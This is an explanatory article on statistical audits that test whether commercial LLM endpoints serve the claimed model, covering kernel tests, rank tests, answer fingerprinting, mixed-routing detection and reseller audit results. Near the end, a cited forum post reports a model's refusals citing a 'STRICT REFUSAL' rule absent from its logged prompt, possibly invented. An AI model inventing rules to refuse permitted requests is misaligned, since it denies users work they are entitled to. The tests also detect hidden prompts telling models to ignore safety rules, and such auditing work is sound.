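With N replies from each source, the unbiased estimate is

(1 / N(N−1)) Σ_(i≠j) k(yᵢ, yⱼ) + (1 / N(N−1)) Σ_(i≠j) k(zᵢ, zⱼ) − (2 / N²) Σ_(i,j) k(yᵢ, zⱼ)

The condition i ≠ j leaves out each reply's comparison with itself. For the exact-match kernel, Gretton and colleagues show that MMD² is the sum of squared differences between the probabilities of each answer, Σ(pᵢ − qᵢ)². Putting the observed shares from the worked example into that sum gives 0.875. This method overestimates MMD² on average, because small samples differ by chance even when they come from the same distribution. Leaving out the self-comparisons corrects the bias and gives 0.625. The corrected estimate can be negative, as it is for just over half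 of the divisions in the example.

Gao and colleagues use this estimate in Model Equality Testing, which they presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. The auditor chooses a distribution π over prompts and collects N prompt–reply pairs from the reference model and N from the endpoint, with the same sampling settings. Written out in full, the hypotheses are

H₀: π(x) P(y | x) = π(x) Q(y | x) for every prompt x and reply y

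H₁: π(x) P(y | x) ≠ π(x) Q(y | x) for at least one x and y

The kernel is zero for replies to different prompts, so the test in effect measures the MMD for each prompt and averages the results. The test covers only the prompts in π, so an endpoint could pass on encyclopedia text and still serve something different for code.

The method needs only text from the two sources. *DiFR* (2025), a paper on verifying a provider's outputs, describes it as usable on fully black-box endpoints because the auditor needs neither logits nor details of the sampling software.

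### Three kernels for text

Gao and colleagues compared three kernels. For replies y and y′, and before any scaling, they are:

- **Exact match** (which they call "one-hot"): 1 if y = y′, and 0 otherwise.
- **All substrings**: Σ_s n_s(y) · n_s(y′), where s runs over every possible sequence of tokens and n_s(y) is the number of times s appears in y.
- **Hamming**: Σᵢ 1{yᵢ = y′ᵢ}, the number of positions at which the two replies have the same token. Filler tokens bring short replies up to the maximum length.

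Here are the scores for two pairs of short replies, counting each word as a token:

| Replies | Exact match | All substrings | Hamming |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the cat sat down" and "the cat lay down" | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| "the cat sat down" and "so the cat sat" | 0 | 6 | 0 |

In the second pair, an extra word at the start shifts everything after it by one place. The two replies still share six substrings, but no position matches, so the Hamming score is zero.

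With the exact-match and all-substrings kernels, the MMD is zero only if P = Q, so either one can in principle detect any difference, given enough replies. The Hamming kernel can miss differences because its average features record how often each token appears at each position, but not which tokens appear together. Suppose one endpoint answers "red car" half the time and "blue van" the other half, while a second endpoint answers "red van" and "blue car" equally often. They never give the same answer, but both use "red" as the first word half the time and "car" as the second word half the time. The Hamming MMD between them is therefore zero, and collecting more replies would not help the test tell them apart.

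Real substitutions are unlikely to produce such a neat coincidence, and Gao and colleagues found that the Hamming kernel needs the fewest replies for most of the changes they tested. Exact matching works poorly on long replies because they hardly ever repeat. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so there are more than 10²⁵⁵ possible replies of 50 tokens. A model will produce only a tiny fraction of these, but a few hundred replies may still contain no duplicates. If so, the exact-match statistic is zero for the real groups and for every shuffled division, and p is 1. The Hamming kernel gets some information from every pair of replies to the same prompt, because even different replies often have a few tokens in the same places. The all-substrings kernel also counts partial matches, but it is slow to compute and had less power at small sample sizes.

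Exact matching works well when only a few answers are possible. Wang and colleagues use it in a test for models that operate software tools. They offer a model several tools that do the same job, such as three ways to create a calendar event, and record only which one it picks. Each of the 20 prompts usually has four to six possible outcomes, so repeats are common. In 630 comparisons between different models, the test detected 65.6% of the differences with five replies per prompt, 94.1% with ten and all of them with 50.

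The kernel also determines what counts as a difference. Rauba and colleagues mention a model that says "Targeted radiation therapy is suggested" one time and "We suggest targeted radiation therapy" another. Their kernel compares meanings, so it would treat these as nearly the same answer, while the Hamming kernel would treat them as quite different. Ignoring the wording makes sense for checking whether the medical advice has changed, but it discards useful evidence for identifying a model, because a substitute may well give the same advice in other words.

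### Simulating the null instead of permuting

Another way to find out how large T can get by chance is to draw two fresh samples from the reference model, compute T between them, and repeat this many times. Because both samples come from P, any difference between them is due to chance. The auditor then checks how often these values reach the T measured between the reference model and the endpoint. The correction in the p-value formula applies here too.

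Gao and colleagues used this method for their main experiments, with 1,000 simulated values of T. Each value needs two samples of 250 replies, so drawing every reply afresh would take 500,000 replies. That is feasible for someone who runs the reference model on their own hardware, but it would be slow and expensive through a paid service. The auditor can reuse the simulated values for other endpoints that claim to serve the same model, if the prompts and sample size stay the same. Permuting needs only the replies the auditor has already collected, which is why Rauba and colleagues prefer it.

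Hemerik and Goeman explain that a simulation draws new data from the null distribution, while a permutation test measures how unusual the real labels are given the replies already collected. If the endpoint serves a substitute, the shuffled groups are drawn from a pool of both models' replies, which can reduce the test's power. The loss seems to be small, since Gao and colleagues found the same trends when they repeated their experiments with permutations.

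### What Model Equality Testing detects

In their main experiment, Gao and colleagues compared five open models from the Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Mistral families with altered versions of themselves. Three of the alterations stored the weights at lower precision (16, 8 or 4 bits). The fourth added a watermark, which slightly changes the choice of words so that software can later recognize the text. The prompts asked the model to continue 25 short passages from Wikipedia in five languages. Each reply was sampled at temperature 1 and was at most 50 tokens long.

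With an average of ten replies per prompt, the Hamming test had a median power of 77.4% at the 5% level. Power varied widely between models. Against an 8-bit copy, for example, it was 100% for Llama 3 70B but only 8% for Llama 3.1 8B, barely above the false-alarm rate.

The test was weak at detecting 16-bit copies, which suggests that the Hamming kernel doesn't capture how they differ from the full 32-bit model. This matters little to an auditor who accepts either precision, but if a contract specifies full precision, passing the test is almost no evidence that the provider has kept to it.

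Light fine-tuning was easier to detect. Gao and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on 1,000 examples with a very small learning rate. After one pass through the data, or 42 training steps, the test detected the change more than half the time. This held whether the model was trained on more Wikipedia passages or on computer code, although the Wikipedia training was detectable sooner. It is a little surprising that training on code noticeably changes how a model continues an encyclopedia article, but this helps auditors because their test prompts don't have to match the provider's training data.

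Those results come from comparing tokens, but many commercial endpoints return only text. Different models also divide text into different tokens, so the auditor has to compare replies character by character. This lowers the test's power to detect quantized and watermarked copies. The test still detected swaps between different models in every simulation, except for swaps within the Llama family.

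These models are now old, but Wang and colleagues repeated the test in 2026 on 36 open models with up to 14 billion weights. It found a difference in all 630 pairs of different models and in none of the 36 comparisons of a model with itself. The lack of false alarms is encouraging, but 36 comparisons are too few to rule out a false alarm rate of 5%.

### The audit of summer 2024

Gao and colleagues then ran the test on 31 commercial endpoints that nine providers offered for four Llama models in the summer of 2024. The results don't show what the same companies serve today.

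Meta had published the weights, so the auditors could run the reference models themselves. Under their composite null, an endpoint failed only if the test rejected a match with both the full-precision and the 16-bit weights. The auditors set α at 1% and again collected an average of ten replies per prompt. They sent the Wikipedia prompts to every endpoint, and also sent coding problems and general chat requests to the endpoints for the two 8B models. The chat prompts cost the most, up to $0.93 per endpoint. All three audits of the cheapest endpoint together cost less than two cents.

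To make the results less dependent on a single sample, the auditors repeated each test on ten samples and failed an endpoint only if at least half of the tests rejected it. This makes an accidental failure very unlikely, but it also makes endpoints with small deviations more likely to pass. If a single test detects a deviation 30% of the time and the ten samples are independent, the endpoint still passes about 85% of the time.

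Eleven of the 31 endpoints failed. Amazon Bedrock and Perplexity accounted for eight of them, and Perplexity's endpoints failed on every set of prompts. The coding and chat prompts produced more failures than the Wikipedia ones, possibly because tasks that rely on knowledge are more sensitive to quantization.

Replies from Perplexity's Llama 3 8B show the kind of difference the test detected. One prompt asked for the continuation of a passage about a book of interviews on horror films. The reference model's three replies continued it in different ways, and only one named St. Martin's Press as the publisher. All three of Perplexity's replies named that publisher and gave the year as 1988. Gao and colleagues conclude that the endpoint's output was less varied than the reference model's. A lower temperature would have that effect, and different weights could too.

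The measured distance for that endpoint was 0.03, about the same as the distance between Llama 3 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo. But a large distance doesn't necessarily mean worse answers. On the coding problems, the distance between two sources explained only about 39% of the variation in how much their accuracy differed.

Percy Liang, one of the paper's three authors, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses the connection and says that no audited provider received the results before publication. Others can check the results using the released data and code.

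### What the false-alarm guarantee covers

The test guarantees a false-alarm rate of at most α only under the null hypothesis the auditor has set up, which includes the prompts, sampling settings, maximum reply length and accepted precisions. The guarantee doesn't cover an endpoint that serves the right weights under other conditions. Wang and colleagues found that a hidden system prompt was often enough to make Model Equality Testing reject the correct model. A failed test is therefore strong evidence of a different distribution, but it doesn't prove that the provider has substituted another model.

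The guarantee doesn't cover passes. Together AI was one of only two audited providers that disclosed a change likely to affect their output, and the change was quantization. If the audited endpoints were among those it had quantized, the test missed a difference the company had announced. That would not be surprising, because in simulations of the whole audit procedure the test practically never detected an 8-bit copy of Llama 3 8B, although it detected an 8-bit copy of Llama 3 70B every time.

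No choice of kernel or sample size can remove this limitation completely. Gretton and colleagues show that for any fixed number of observations, some pairs of distributions are too hard to tell apart. To apply their construction to an endpoint, suppose a provider collects 62,500 replies from the genuine model to a prompt and answers each request with one of these at random. The endpoint's output distribution differs from the model's because it can never produce a new reply. But an auditor who sends the prompt 250 times has a more than 60% chance of never receiving the same stored reply twice. If none repeat, the auditor has 250 independent replies from the genuine model, which no test can distinguish from the reference model's. A larger store would make detection even less likely.

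An auditor can measure the test's power against the substitutions that seem most likely. Before testing a provider of Llama 3 8B, they could run the same test, with the same prompts and number of replies, on their own 4-bit and 8-bit copies. If the test detects the 4-bit copy in 95 of 100 trials and the 8-bit copy in only 5, a pass is good evidence that the provider isn't serving a 4-bit version but no evidence about whether it is serving an 8-bit one.

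## Can same-model checks be made cheap enough to run all the time?

Same-model checks are now cheap enough to run every day. The cheapest tests from 2026 use a few hundred very short replies and cost between a fraction of a cent and about five cents per audit, even for expensive models. The remaining problems are false alarms, which add up when an auditor repeats a test, and providers that use a different model for only some replies.

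Model Equality Testing needed 250 replies of up to 50 tokens from the endpoint for its main results. Newer methods save money in different ways. Bruckner's method uses single-word replies. The rank-based uniformity test requests one reply per prompt from the endpoint and does the rest of the sampling on the auditor's own copy of the model. Distributional fingerprint auditing has the endpoint choose from short lists and compares its choices with a stored reference.

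### One-word answers in four languages

Bruckner's one-word method, from July 2026, uses ten trivial tasks in each of four languages, and each of the 40 combinations of task and language is called a cell. In one cell, Bruckner asked each model 30 times in English for a random number between 1 and 100. GPT-4o returned a mix of 42, 37 and 57, Claude Sonnet 5 mostly returned 47, and Qwen3-Max returned 42 every time.

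The distance between two endpoints in one cell is the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD). If pᵢ and qᵢ are the shares of answer i at the two endpoints, and mᵢ is the average of pᵢ and qᵢ, then

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σᵢ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ / mᵢ) + ½ Σᵢ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ / mᵢ)

An answer that an endpoint never returns adds nothing to that endpoint's sum. Suppose one endpoint returns 42 three times in four and 37 otherwise, while another returns 47 three times in four and 42 otherwise. Their JSD is 0.59. The verifier averages the JSD over all the cells and compares the average with the threshold.

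Bruckner chose the threshold using the same genuine and impostor trials that gave the equal error rate of 7.3%. The median distance was 0.140 between two halves of one model's answers and 0.463 between different models, but the two sets of distances overlap.

Fewer cells make the audit cheaper but less reliable. With 15 repetitions per cell, the figures are:

| Cells | Requests to the endpoint | Equal error rate |
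|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 23.3% |
| 4 | 60 | 13.2% |
| 8 | 120 | 10.6% |
| 16 | 240 | 9.5% |
| 40 | 600 | 7.3% |

The figures in every row except the last are averages over random choices of cells. The choice matters most when there are few cells. With four cells, the rate ranged from 9% to 18% in the middle 90% of choices. A 16-cell audit costs a few hundredths of a cent for a typically priced model and a few cents for the most expensive.

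The 7.3% false-acceptance rate is an average over very different impostors. Most of the 27,060 impostor trials, which pair each of the 165 models with every other, involve unrelated models. Bruckner's family counts include 30 Qwen models, 21 GPT models and six other families with at least eight members each. About 2,100 of the impostor trials, or 8%, pair siblings from within one of these eight families. In principle, almost all of the nearly 2,000 impostor trials that passed at the equal-error threshold could have been between siblings. The test would then accept a sibling more than 90% of the time and still have an average false-acceptance rate of 7.3%.

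The paper gives no separate error rate for models from the same family. Bruckner has released the raw answers, so anyone could calculate one by repeating the impostor trials within each family. The rate is probably well above 7.3%, because a model's nearest neighbour came from its own family in about 60% of cases. This rate would be the most useful number for a customer who suspects they are being served a cheaper model from the same developer.

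The method also doesn't cover every endpoint. Bruckner excluded models that always reason before they answer, because a word chosen after reasoning comes from a different process than a word produced immediately. Bruckner also excluded some flagship chat endpoints that showed no reasoning but used 40 to 60 tokens to return one visible word.

Asking the same question repeatedly could also lead a provider to return cached replies, which should be unusually uniform and fast. Bruckner checked response times in 2,040 cells where a model had given only one answer at temperature 1. Only 14 were much faster than usual for their model, and none of those was near-instant.

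### Ranking one reply among a hundred

The rank-based uniformity test reduces the number of replies an auditor has to buy. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, designed it for models whose weights are public, and presented it at ICLR in 2026. The auditor runs a trusted copy of the model locally and can sample from it as often as they like. The procedure is:

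1. Send 100 different prompts to the endpoint, once each.
2. Generate 100 replies to each prompt with the local copy.
3. Score every reply by how predictable its words are to the local copy.
4. For each prompt, find where the endpoint's reply ranks among the 100 local ones.
5. Test whether the 100 ranks are spread evenly from 0 to 1.

To score a reply, the auditor has the local model rank the possible next tokens at each position, from most to least probable. The score is the logarithm of the actual token's rank, averaged over the reply. A three-token reply whose tokens were the first, first and fourth choices scores (0 + 0 + ln 4)/3, or about 0.46. Zhu and colleagues tried five scores, including the log-likelihood, and chose this one because it best separated the models they compared.

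If sᵢ is the score of the endpoint's reply to prompt i, and the local copy gives m replies, the rank is

rᵢ = (number of local scores below sᵢ + Uᵢ × number equal to sᵢ) / m

where Uᵢ is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If 62 of 100 local replies score lower, 10 score the same and Uᵢ is 0.3, the rank is 0.65. When the endpoint serves the same model under the same settings, its reply is simply one more draw from the same distribution and is equally likely to land anywhere in the order. A substitute may choose words that the reference model finds less likely, so its ranks will bunch towards 1.

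The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures how far n ranks, sorted from lowest to highest, are from an even spread:

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σᵢ [ (2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎ ]²

With four prompts, perfectly even ranks would be 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875, and ω² would be 0.02. Ranks of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 give an ω² of 0.61, which is enough to reject equality at the 5% level.

The test needs token probabilities only from the reference model, so it works on a provider that returns only text. The auditor feeds that text to a local copy of the reference model to calculate the score. Among later papers, Fang and colleagues mention local access to the reference model, and *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also mentions its logits, but neither means that the endpoint has to reveal probabilities. An outsider can't use the test to check a reseller of GPT-6 or Claude,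 because only the developer can run the reference model.

Zhu and colleagues compared the rank test with the Maximum Mean Discrepancy (MMD) test from Model Equality Testing. Each test used 100 replies from the endpoint, but the MMD test sent ten prompts ten times each. They varied the share of requests that went to the substitute model and averaged each test's power over all shares from 0 to 100%. A test that rejected 5% of the time regardless of which model the endpoint served would score 0.05.

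| Substitute | Rank test | MMD test |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit copy of Gemma 2 9B | 0.392 | 0.214 |
| 4-bit copy of Llama 3.2 3B | 0.642 | 0.625 |
| 4-bit copy of Mistral 7B | 0.586 | 0.500 |
| 8-bit copy of Gemma 2 9B | 0.049 | 0.043 |
| 8-bit copy of Llama 3.2 3B | 0.132 | 0.158 |
| 8-bit copy of Mistral 7B | 0.049 | 0.090 |

The rank test did better on the 4-bit copies but failed on two of the 8-bit ones. It easily detected hidden system prompts that told a model to ignore its safety rules, with scores from 0.86 to 0.90. It also detected fine-tuning on 500 examples within the first pass through the data, and it generally beat the MMD test when the provider swapped in a different model. All of these models are small and date from 2024, and the paper tests none with more than 11 billion weights.

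Another advantage of using 100 different prompts is that they can be ordinary questions. Zhu and colleagues took theirs from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and didn't need to repeat any. Querying the endpoint costs little, but the auditor needs a graphics processor to generate 10,000 local replies for each new set of prompts.

The score is also less sensitive to formatting than a character-by-character comparison. Hugging Face's service for Mistral 7B dropped the space at the start of each reply, which shifted every character by one place. The MMD test flagged the service in every trial, and the rank test flagged it in 19%. After Zhu and colleagues restored the space, the MMD test flagged it in 21%.

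### Distributional fingerprint auditing

Miao and colleagues published distributional fingerprint auditing (DFA) in October 2026. Like Bruckner, they count short answers, but they replace the distance threshold with a statistical test, so each audit gives an approximate p-value. The auditor needs only text from both sides, so the method works on closed models.

DFA has five prompts, two in Chinese and three in English, which ask for a choice from a fixed set of letters, numbers or colours. It sends each prompt to the reference endpoint 1,000 times and keeps the answer counts for later audits. An audit sends each prompt to the suspect endpoint 50 times, for 250 requests in total. Replies that break the format count as a separate answer, because models differ in how often they fail to follow instructions.

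For each prompt, the auditor puts the counts in a table with one row per endpoint and calculates Pearson's chi-squared statistic:

χ² = Σ (observed count − expected count)² / expected count

The expected counts are what each endpoint would have produced if both had the pooled answer frequencies. If the reference model answered "7" 600 times in 1,000 and the suspect answered it 10 times in 50, the pooled frequency is 58%, so the expected counts are about 581 and 29. The gap between 10 and 29 is far too large to be chance. Comparing the statistic with the chi-squared distribution gives a p-value, but this approximation is worse for rare answers, because an answer with a frequency of 1% has an expected count of only 0.5 in 50 replies.

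The five p-values might be 0.001, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. Their average is 0.44, which hides the one prompt that separated the endpoints. DFA instead uses the Cauchy combination test:

T = (1/J) Σⱼ tan[π(½ − pⱼ)]

p = ½ − arctan(T)/π

where J is the number of prompts. The tangent turns 0.001 into about 318 and the other four p-values into numbers between −0.73 and 0.32. The average T is therefore 63.5, and the combined p-value is 0.005. This is about the same as the Bonferroni correction would give, since 5 × 0.001 is 0.005. Unlike a simple product of p-values, the Cauchy formula remains a good approximation for small p-values when the prompts are not independent, as may happen if a provider's routing affects several of them at once.

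The formula turns a p-value close to 1 into a huge negative number, which can cancel the evidence from every other prompt. DFA's written procedure sets p to 1 when both endpoints give the same single answer every time, so an implementation must exclude those prompts from the average.

Miao and colleagues tested 16 models from ten families, including Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GLM-5.3. They treated each model in turn as the claimed one and the other 15 as substitutes, and ran 1,000 audits on each of the 240 pairs. The average p-value was between about 0.5 and 0.6 when the endpoint served the claimed model, and usually between 0.0001 and 0.001 when it served another. The hardest substitution to detect was Tencent's Hy3 sold as GLM-5.3, with an average p-value of about 0.005. The test also clearly separated models within the Claude, DeepSeek and MiMo families. This is better evidence about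 models from the same family than Bruckner's average, but it covers only a few families, and none of the substitutes was a quantized copy of the claimed model.

For four of the models, Miao and colleagues also report the share of correct decisions at the 5% level. It exceeded 99.5% with 50 replies per prompt. With ten, it was 97.8% for DeepSeek Flash and 91.5% for GLM-5.3. These averages are a poor measure of false alarms, because the honest endpoint is only one of the 16 cases in each. A test that caught every substitute could average 99.5% and still wrongly flag the honest endpoint 8% of the time.

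An audit cost 0.3 cents for DeepSeek Flash, 1.4 cents for GLM-5.3, 3.5 cents for GPT-6 Sol and 4.8 cents for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Collecting the reference answers cost 20 times as much, but the auditor pays for them only once per model version. By comparison, Fang and colleagues' test on obscure numerical facts costs about 67 cents per audit for GPT-6 Astra.

| Method | Statistic | Calibration | Requests per audit | What the reference must supply |
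|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-word answers (Bruckner) | Average JSD over the cells | Genuine and impostor pairs | 240 with 16 cells, 600 with 40 | Text |
| Rank-based uniformity test (Zhu and colleagues) | Cramér–von Mises statistic on the ranks | Known distribution for even ranks | 100 | Token probabilities from a local copy |
| DFA (Miao and colleagues) | Chi-squared p-values, combined by the Cauchy formula | Approximate null distribution | 250 | Text |

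### When only some requests go to a substitute

Mixed routing means serving the claimed model for some requests and a substitute for the rest. If a share w of requests goes to the substitute, the endpoint's answers follow a blend of the two models:

P_endpoint = (1 − w) · P_claimed + w · P_substitute

Suppose the claimed model answers "7" to one of DFA's prompts 60% of the time and the substitute does so 20% of the time. With 50 answers from the endpoint and 1,000 stored reference answers, a test on this prompt at the 5% level would perform roughly as follows:

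| Share substituted | Frequency of "7" | Gap from the reference | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 40 points | over 99% |
| 50% | 40% | 20 points | 80% |
| 25% | 50% | 10 points | 29% |
| 10% | 56% | 4 points | 9% |

The gap shrinks in proportion to the share, and the number of answers needed grows with the inverse square of the gap. Detecting a 50% share with 80% power takes about 50 answers. A 10% share is a fifth as large, so detecting it at the same power takes about 25 times as many answers, or about 1,200. An auditor who sends 50 requests a day would have enough after 24 days if neither the routing nor the reference model changed during that time. The reference sample would also have to grow, because with only 1,000 stored answers, the uncertainty in the reference limits the power to about 72%, however many answers the auditor collects from the endpoint.

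DFA can also estimate the share, w. For each candidate substitute, it finds the value of w that makes the endpoint's answers most likely, then picks the candidate that fits best. In the example, if "7" came back 50% of the time and the auditor knew the substitute, the estimate would be 25%. Miao and colleagues simulated mixed routing by drawing from their stored answers. For an even mixture, the typical error in the estimated share was 6.1 percentage points with 50 answers per prompt and 3.0 points with 200. The true substitute was always among the 15 candidates, but a real relay might use a model that isn't on the list.

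Fang and colleagues put a batch of up to ten questions in each request. Their test assumes that a relay, a service that passes requests on to other providers, sends the whole request to one model, so a substituted request should produce several mismatches at once. The auditor sends every batch to the suspect endpoint twice and compares both results with one from the reference. Each suspect result adds 1 to the statistic if it has a larger share of mismatches than the reference result, subtracts 1 if it has a smaller share, and adds nothing if the shares are equal.

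The auditor shuffles the "reference" label among the three results for each batch to find out how large the total can get by chance. This works like a permutation test on single replies, except that the independent units are whole batches. In Fang and colleagues' simulations, the test detected substitution 95% of the time even when only 15% of requests went to the substitute.

Fang and colleagues estimate the substitute's share by dividing the observed rise in mismatches above the reference by the rise that a full switch to the substitute would cause. If mismatches rise by 3 percentage points and a full switch would raise them by 20, the estimated share is 15%. With a different substitute that would raise them by 40 points, the estimate would be only 7.5%. When the substitute is unknown, they therefore report the range over all the candidates.

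These estimates assume that routing doesn't depend on a request's content. A provider may route requests it recognises as tests differently, so the share measured in an audit may differ from the share customers get.

### Testing every day

At the prices above, a daily DFA audit would cost about $18 a year for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and about $1 for DeepSeek Flash. At the 5% significance level, the auditor should expect about 18 false alarms a year. Reducing that to one would require a level of about 0.27%.

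DFA can reach that level, but not a much stricter one. It raises any single-prompt p-value below 0.0001 to 0.0001, so the combined p-value can't go below 0.0001. Someone who checks 16 endpoints every day and wants no more than a 5% chance of any false alarm in a year would need a level of about 0.000009 under the Bonferroni correction, which no DFA result could reach. Requiring several failed audits in a row would be more practical, although the failures wouldn't be fully independent because every audit uses the same stored reference answers.

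An auditor who only needs to detect changes can use an even cheaper test. Chauvin and colleagues request one output token and compare its average log probabilities over time. Their method can detect a single step of fine-tuning and costs about a thousandth as much as earlier ones, but it works only on endpoints that return log probabilities. Their second method works on endpoints that return only text, using prompts for which the model's top two tokens are almost equally likely. It costs about a thirtieth as much as existing methods and performs about as well as the best ones that use log probabilities. They found suitable prompts for most of the endpoints they tested.

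A change test compares an endpoint with its own past, so it can't detect a provider that has served a substitute from the first day. An auditor could still use it to make continuous checking much cheaper, by comparing the endpoint with the reference model once, running the change test every hour, and repeating the full comparison only after a change.

Zhang and colleagues recommend something similar for researchers who must use an unofficial reseller. They suggest mixing a small, fixed set of fingerprint questions into the work every day or every few thousand requests, because resellers can switch models without notice.

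### What audits found in resale markets

Zhang and colleagues found 17 shadow APIs used in 187 academic papers, 116 of which had been accepted at peer-reviewed venues. People who gave no verifiable identity ran 15 of the services, and four of the 17 had closed by the time the study appeared.

The detailed audit covered 24 endpoints at three of the services between September and December 2025. Eleven failed fingerprint verification with LLMmap, and three more matched the right model but were unusually far from its official fingerprint. Model Equality Testing rejected equality in 40 of 66 comparisons.

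Some of the 11 failures are less convincing than others. In seven, LLMmap named another model from the same developer, and many of the mistakes such tools make are of this kind. Two of those seven matched a more expensive model, such as GPT-5 instead of GPT-5 mini, and a reseller has no obvious reason to give customers a better model than they paid for. Two others involved DeepSeek's reasoning model, which behaved like the version that answers without reasoning. That could be due to a changed setting rather than a different checkpoint.

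The failures in which LLMmap matched an endpoint to another developer's model look more serious, but the name it returned may still be wrong. It identified the GPT-5 endpoints at two services as GLM-4-9B, a small open model. These endpoints scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on a competition-level mathematics test, which is very unlikely for a model with 9 billion weights. Since LLMmap always returns the nearest name on its list, the endpoints were probably serving a stronger model that the list didn't include, or GPT-5 itself in an unusual configuration.

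To check their tools, Zhang and colleagues set up three honest endpoints and three with known substitutes. LLMmap wrongly flagged honest endpoints in 3% of trials and missed substitutes in 5%. For Model Equality Testing, the figures were 4.7% and 18.7%. These rates make it unlikely that all 11 failures were false alarms, but the rates come from only six endpoints, and the real services may have used configurations that the trials didn't include.

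Some endpoints passed the fingerprint check and still gave much worse answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash matched its official fingerprint at all three services, but its accuracy on medical exam questions fell from 84% to about 37%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers served the real model with its reasoning switched off or cut short to save money. If so, customers received the right checkpoint but not the instance they expected. Conversely, the model sold as GPT-4o mini at one service matched the fingerprint of Qwen2.5-7B, but a customer who checked only scores on a test of graduate-level science would not have noticed, because Qwen2.5-7B scores within two points of the real GPT-4o mini.

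Fang and colleagues audited 28 endpoints on six relay platforms and flagged seven, most of them sold as premium closed models. If all 28 had served the advertised model, a test at the 5% level should have flagged no more than one or two on average. Bruckner's survey of a mainstream gateway found fewer striking cases. The strongest was Palmyra X5, which the company Writer sells as its own model. Its one-word answers were 0.141 away from those of an open Qwen3 model with 235 billion weights, about the typical distance between two samples from one model. Bruckner calls this a statistical similarity and doesn't accuse the company of fraud. Fang and colleagues likewise describe their seven endpoints only as inconsistent with the reference.

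## When does an honest provider fail a same-model test?

An honest provider fails a same-model test when its software, settings or added instructions make the right weights produce different text from the reference deployment. Published false-alarm rates often omit these failures. Miao and colleagues, for example, count a rejection as a false positive only if the endpoint serves the claimed model under the reference configuration, so their rate excludes honest providers rejected for using a different configuration.

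In tests of IRIS, the method based on random digits and strings, Zhang and colleagues changed only the model's settings. The audit never flagged the model when the settings stayed the same. It flagged 8% of small temperature changes, 30% of large ones and 60% of switches to temperature zero. It also flagged 61% of switches between minimum and high reasoning effort, compared with 78% of switches to a different base model.

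### Shifts and noise

Some differences in how a provider serves a model shift its answers in the same direction on every request, so an auditor who collects more replies is more likely to reject the endpoint. Other differences vary from request to request with no consistent direction, and a test with a few hundred replies can't distinguish them from the ordinary random variation from sampling.

Rounding differences are usually too small to detect without a very large sample. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, ran the same weights on several inference engines, the programs that load a model and generate its text. On most engines, the log probability of the leading token stayed within about 0.01 of the reference. A difference of 0.01 would move an answer's probability from 60% to 60.6% or 59.4%. To detect that change with 80% power, an auditor would need roughly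 100,000 replies from both the provider and the reference.

At temperature zero, the same tiny change can affect which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen, and so alter the rest of the reply. In Bruckner's survey of one-word answers, 90.4% of task-language combinations gave the same answer every time at temperature zero within one provider, but 84.5% did when the providers' answers were pooled.

In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found that temperature-zero outputs never matched exactly over 100 queries, so a check that required identical text would fail honest providers. They are sometimes also credited with finding large distances between deployments of the same model, but they cite Gao and colleagues' 2024 audit for those distances and give no measurements of their own.

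| Difference in serving | What it does to the replies | Shift or noise |
|---|---|---|
| Batching and order of arithmetic | Moves probabilities slightly, in no consistent direction | Mostly noise, except at temperature zero |
| Fewer bits per weight | Applies the same rounding to every request | Shift, often small at 8 bits |
| Different chat template or extra start token | Changes the text the model receives | Shift |
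| Hidden system prompt | Adds instructions | Shift, often large |
| Ignored temperature or reasoning setting | Makes answers more or less varied, or changes how the model reaches them | Shift |
| Truncation of unlikely tokens | Removes rare answers | Shift |
| Repetition or presence penalty | Makes the model avoid words it has already used | Shift |
| Stored replies | Returns old text again | Shift, and the replies are no longer independent |
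| Silent update | Replaces the weights | Shift |

### How the same weights produce different answers

The inference engine can change a model's results a great deal, mainly because of settings that an operator may not know about. Pape and colleagues compared five engines with a reference program, using 16-bit weights, temperature zero, the same prompts and the same type of graphics processor. DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B, a small reasoning model, solved 78.5% of a set of school mathematics problems on the reference program and 61.9% on the Ollama engine.

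Two defaults account for much of that gap. Ollama added a token marking the start of the text, even though Pape and colleagues had configured it to leave the prompt unchanged. Removing the token raised the score by 7.35 percentage points. Ollama also applied a repetition penalty, which makes tokens that have already appeared less likely, and switching it off raised the score by 11.67 points. The extra token is a small example of the problem that chat templates can cause. These templates are the fixed markup that separates the user's message from the system prompt and the reply. If a provider's template differs slightly, the model receives a different prompt even when the customer types the same question.

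Old software can also ignore a customer's settings. In 2025, Microsoft's Azure service scored only 80% on a benchmark when running the open model gpt-oss-120b. Willison, a software developer and blogger, quotes a Microsoft employee who said that an old version of the vLLM engine had ignored the requested reasoning effort and used "medium" for everyone. Before Microsoft fixed this, a same-model test could well have failed the endpoint even though nothing was wrong with its weights.

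An honest endpoint can fail a same-model test if it ignores the requested temperature. In the earlier three-token example, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raised the leading token's probability from 67% to 87%. Suppose an auditor asks for temperature 1 but the endpoint always uses 0.5. With 50 replies from the endpoint and 1,000 from the reference, a test of the leading token's frequency at the 5% level would reject this honest endpoint more than nine times in ten.

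Truncation has a smaller effect in this example. A top-p setting of 0.9 keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to at least 90%. Here the top two are enough, so the third token never appears and the others rise to 73% and 27%. Methods that rely on rare answers are especially sensitive to truncation because it removes those answers first.

A hidden system prompt is harder to confirm from outside. *the name is not the model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares two routes to a model sold under one name. On one route, about one refusal in ten cited a numbered "STRICT REFUSAL" rule that was absent from the logged prompt, while no refusal on the other route did. The model may have invented the rule, or the provider's software may have inserted it, and a customer can't tell which.

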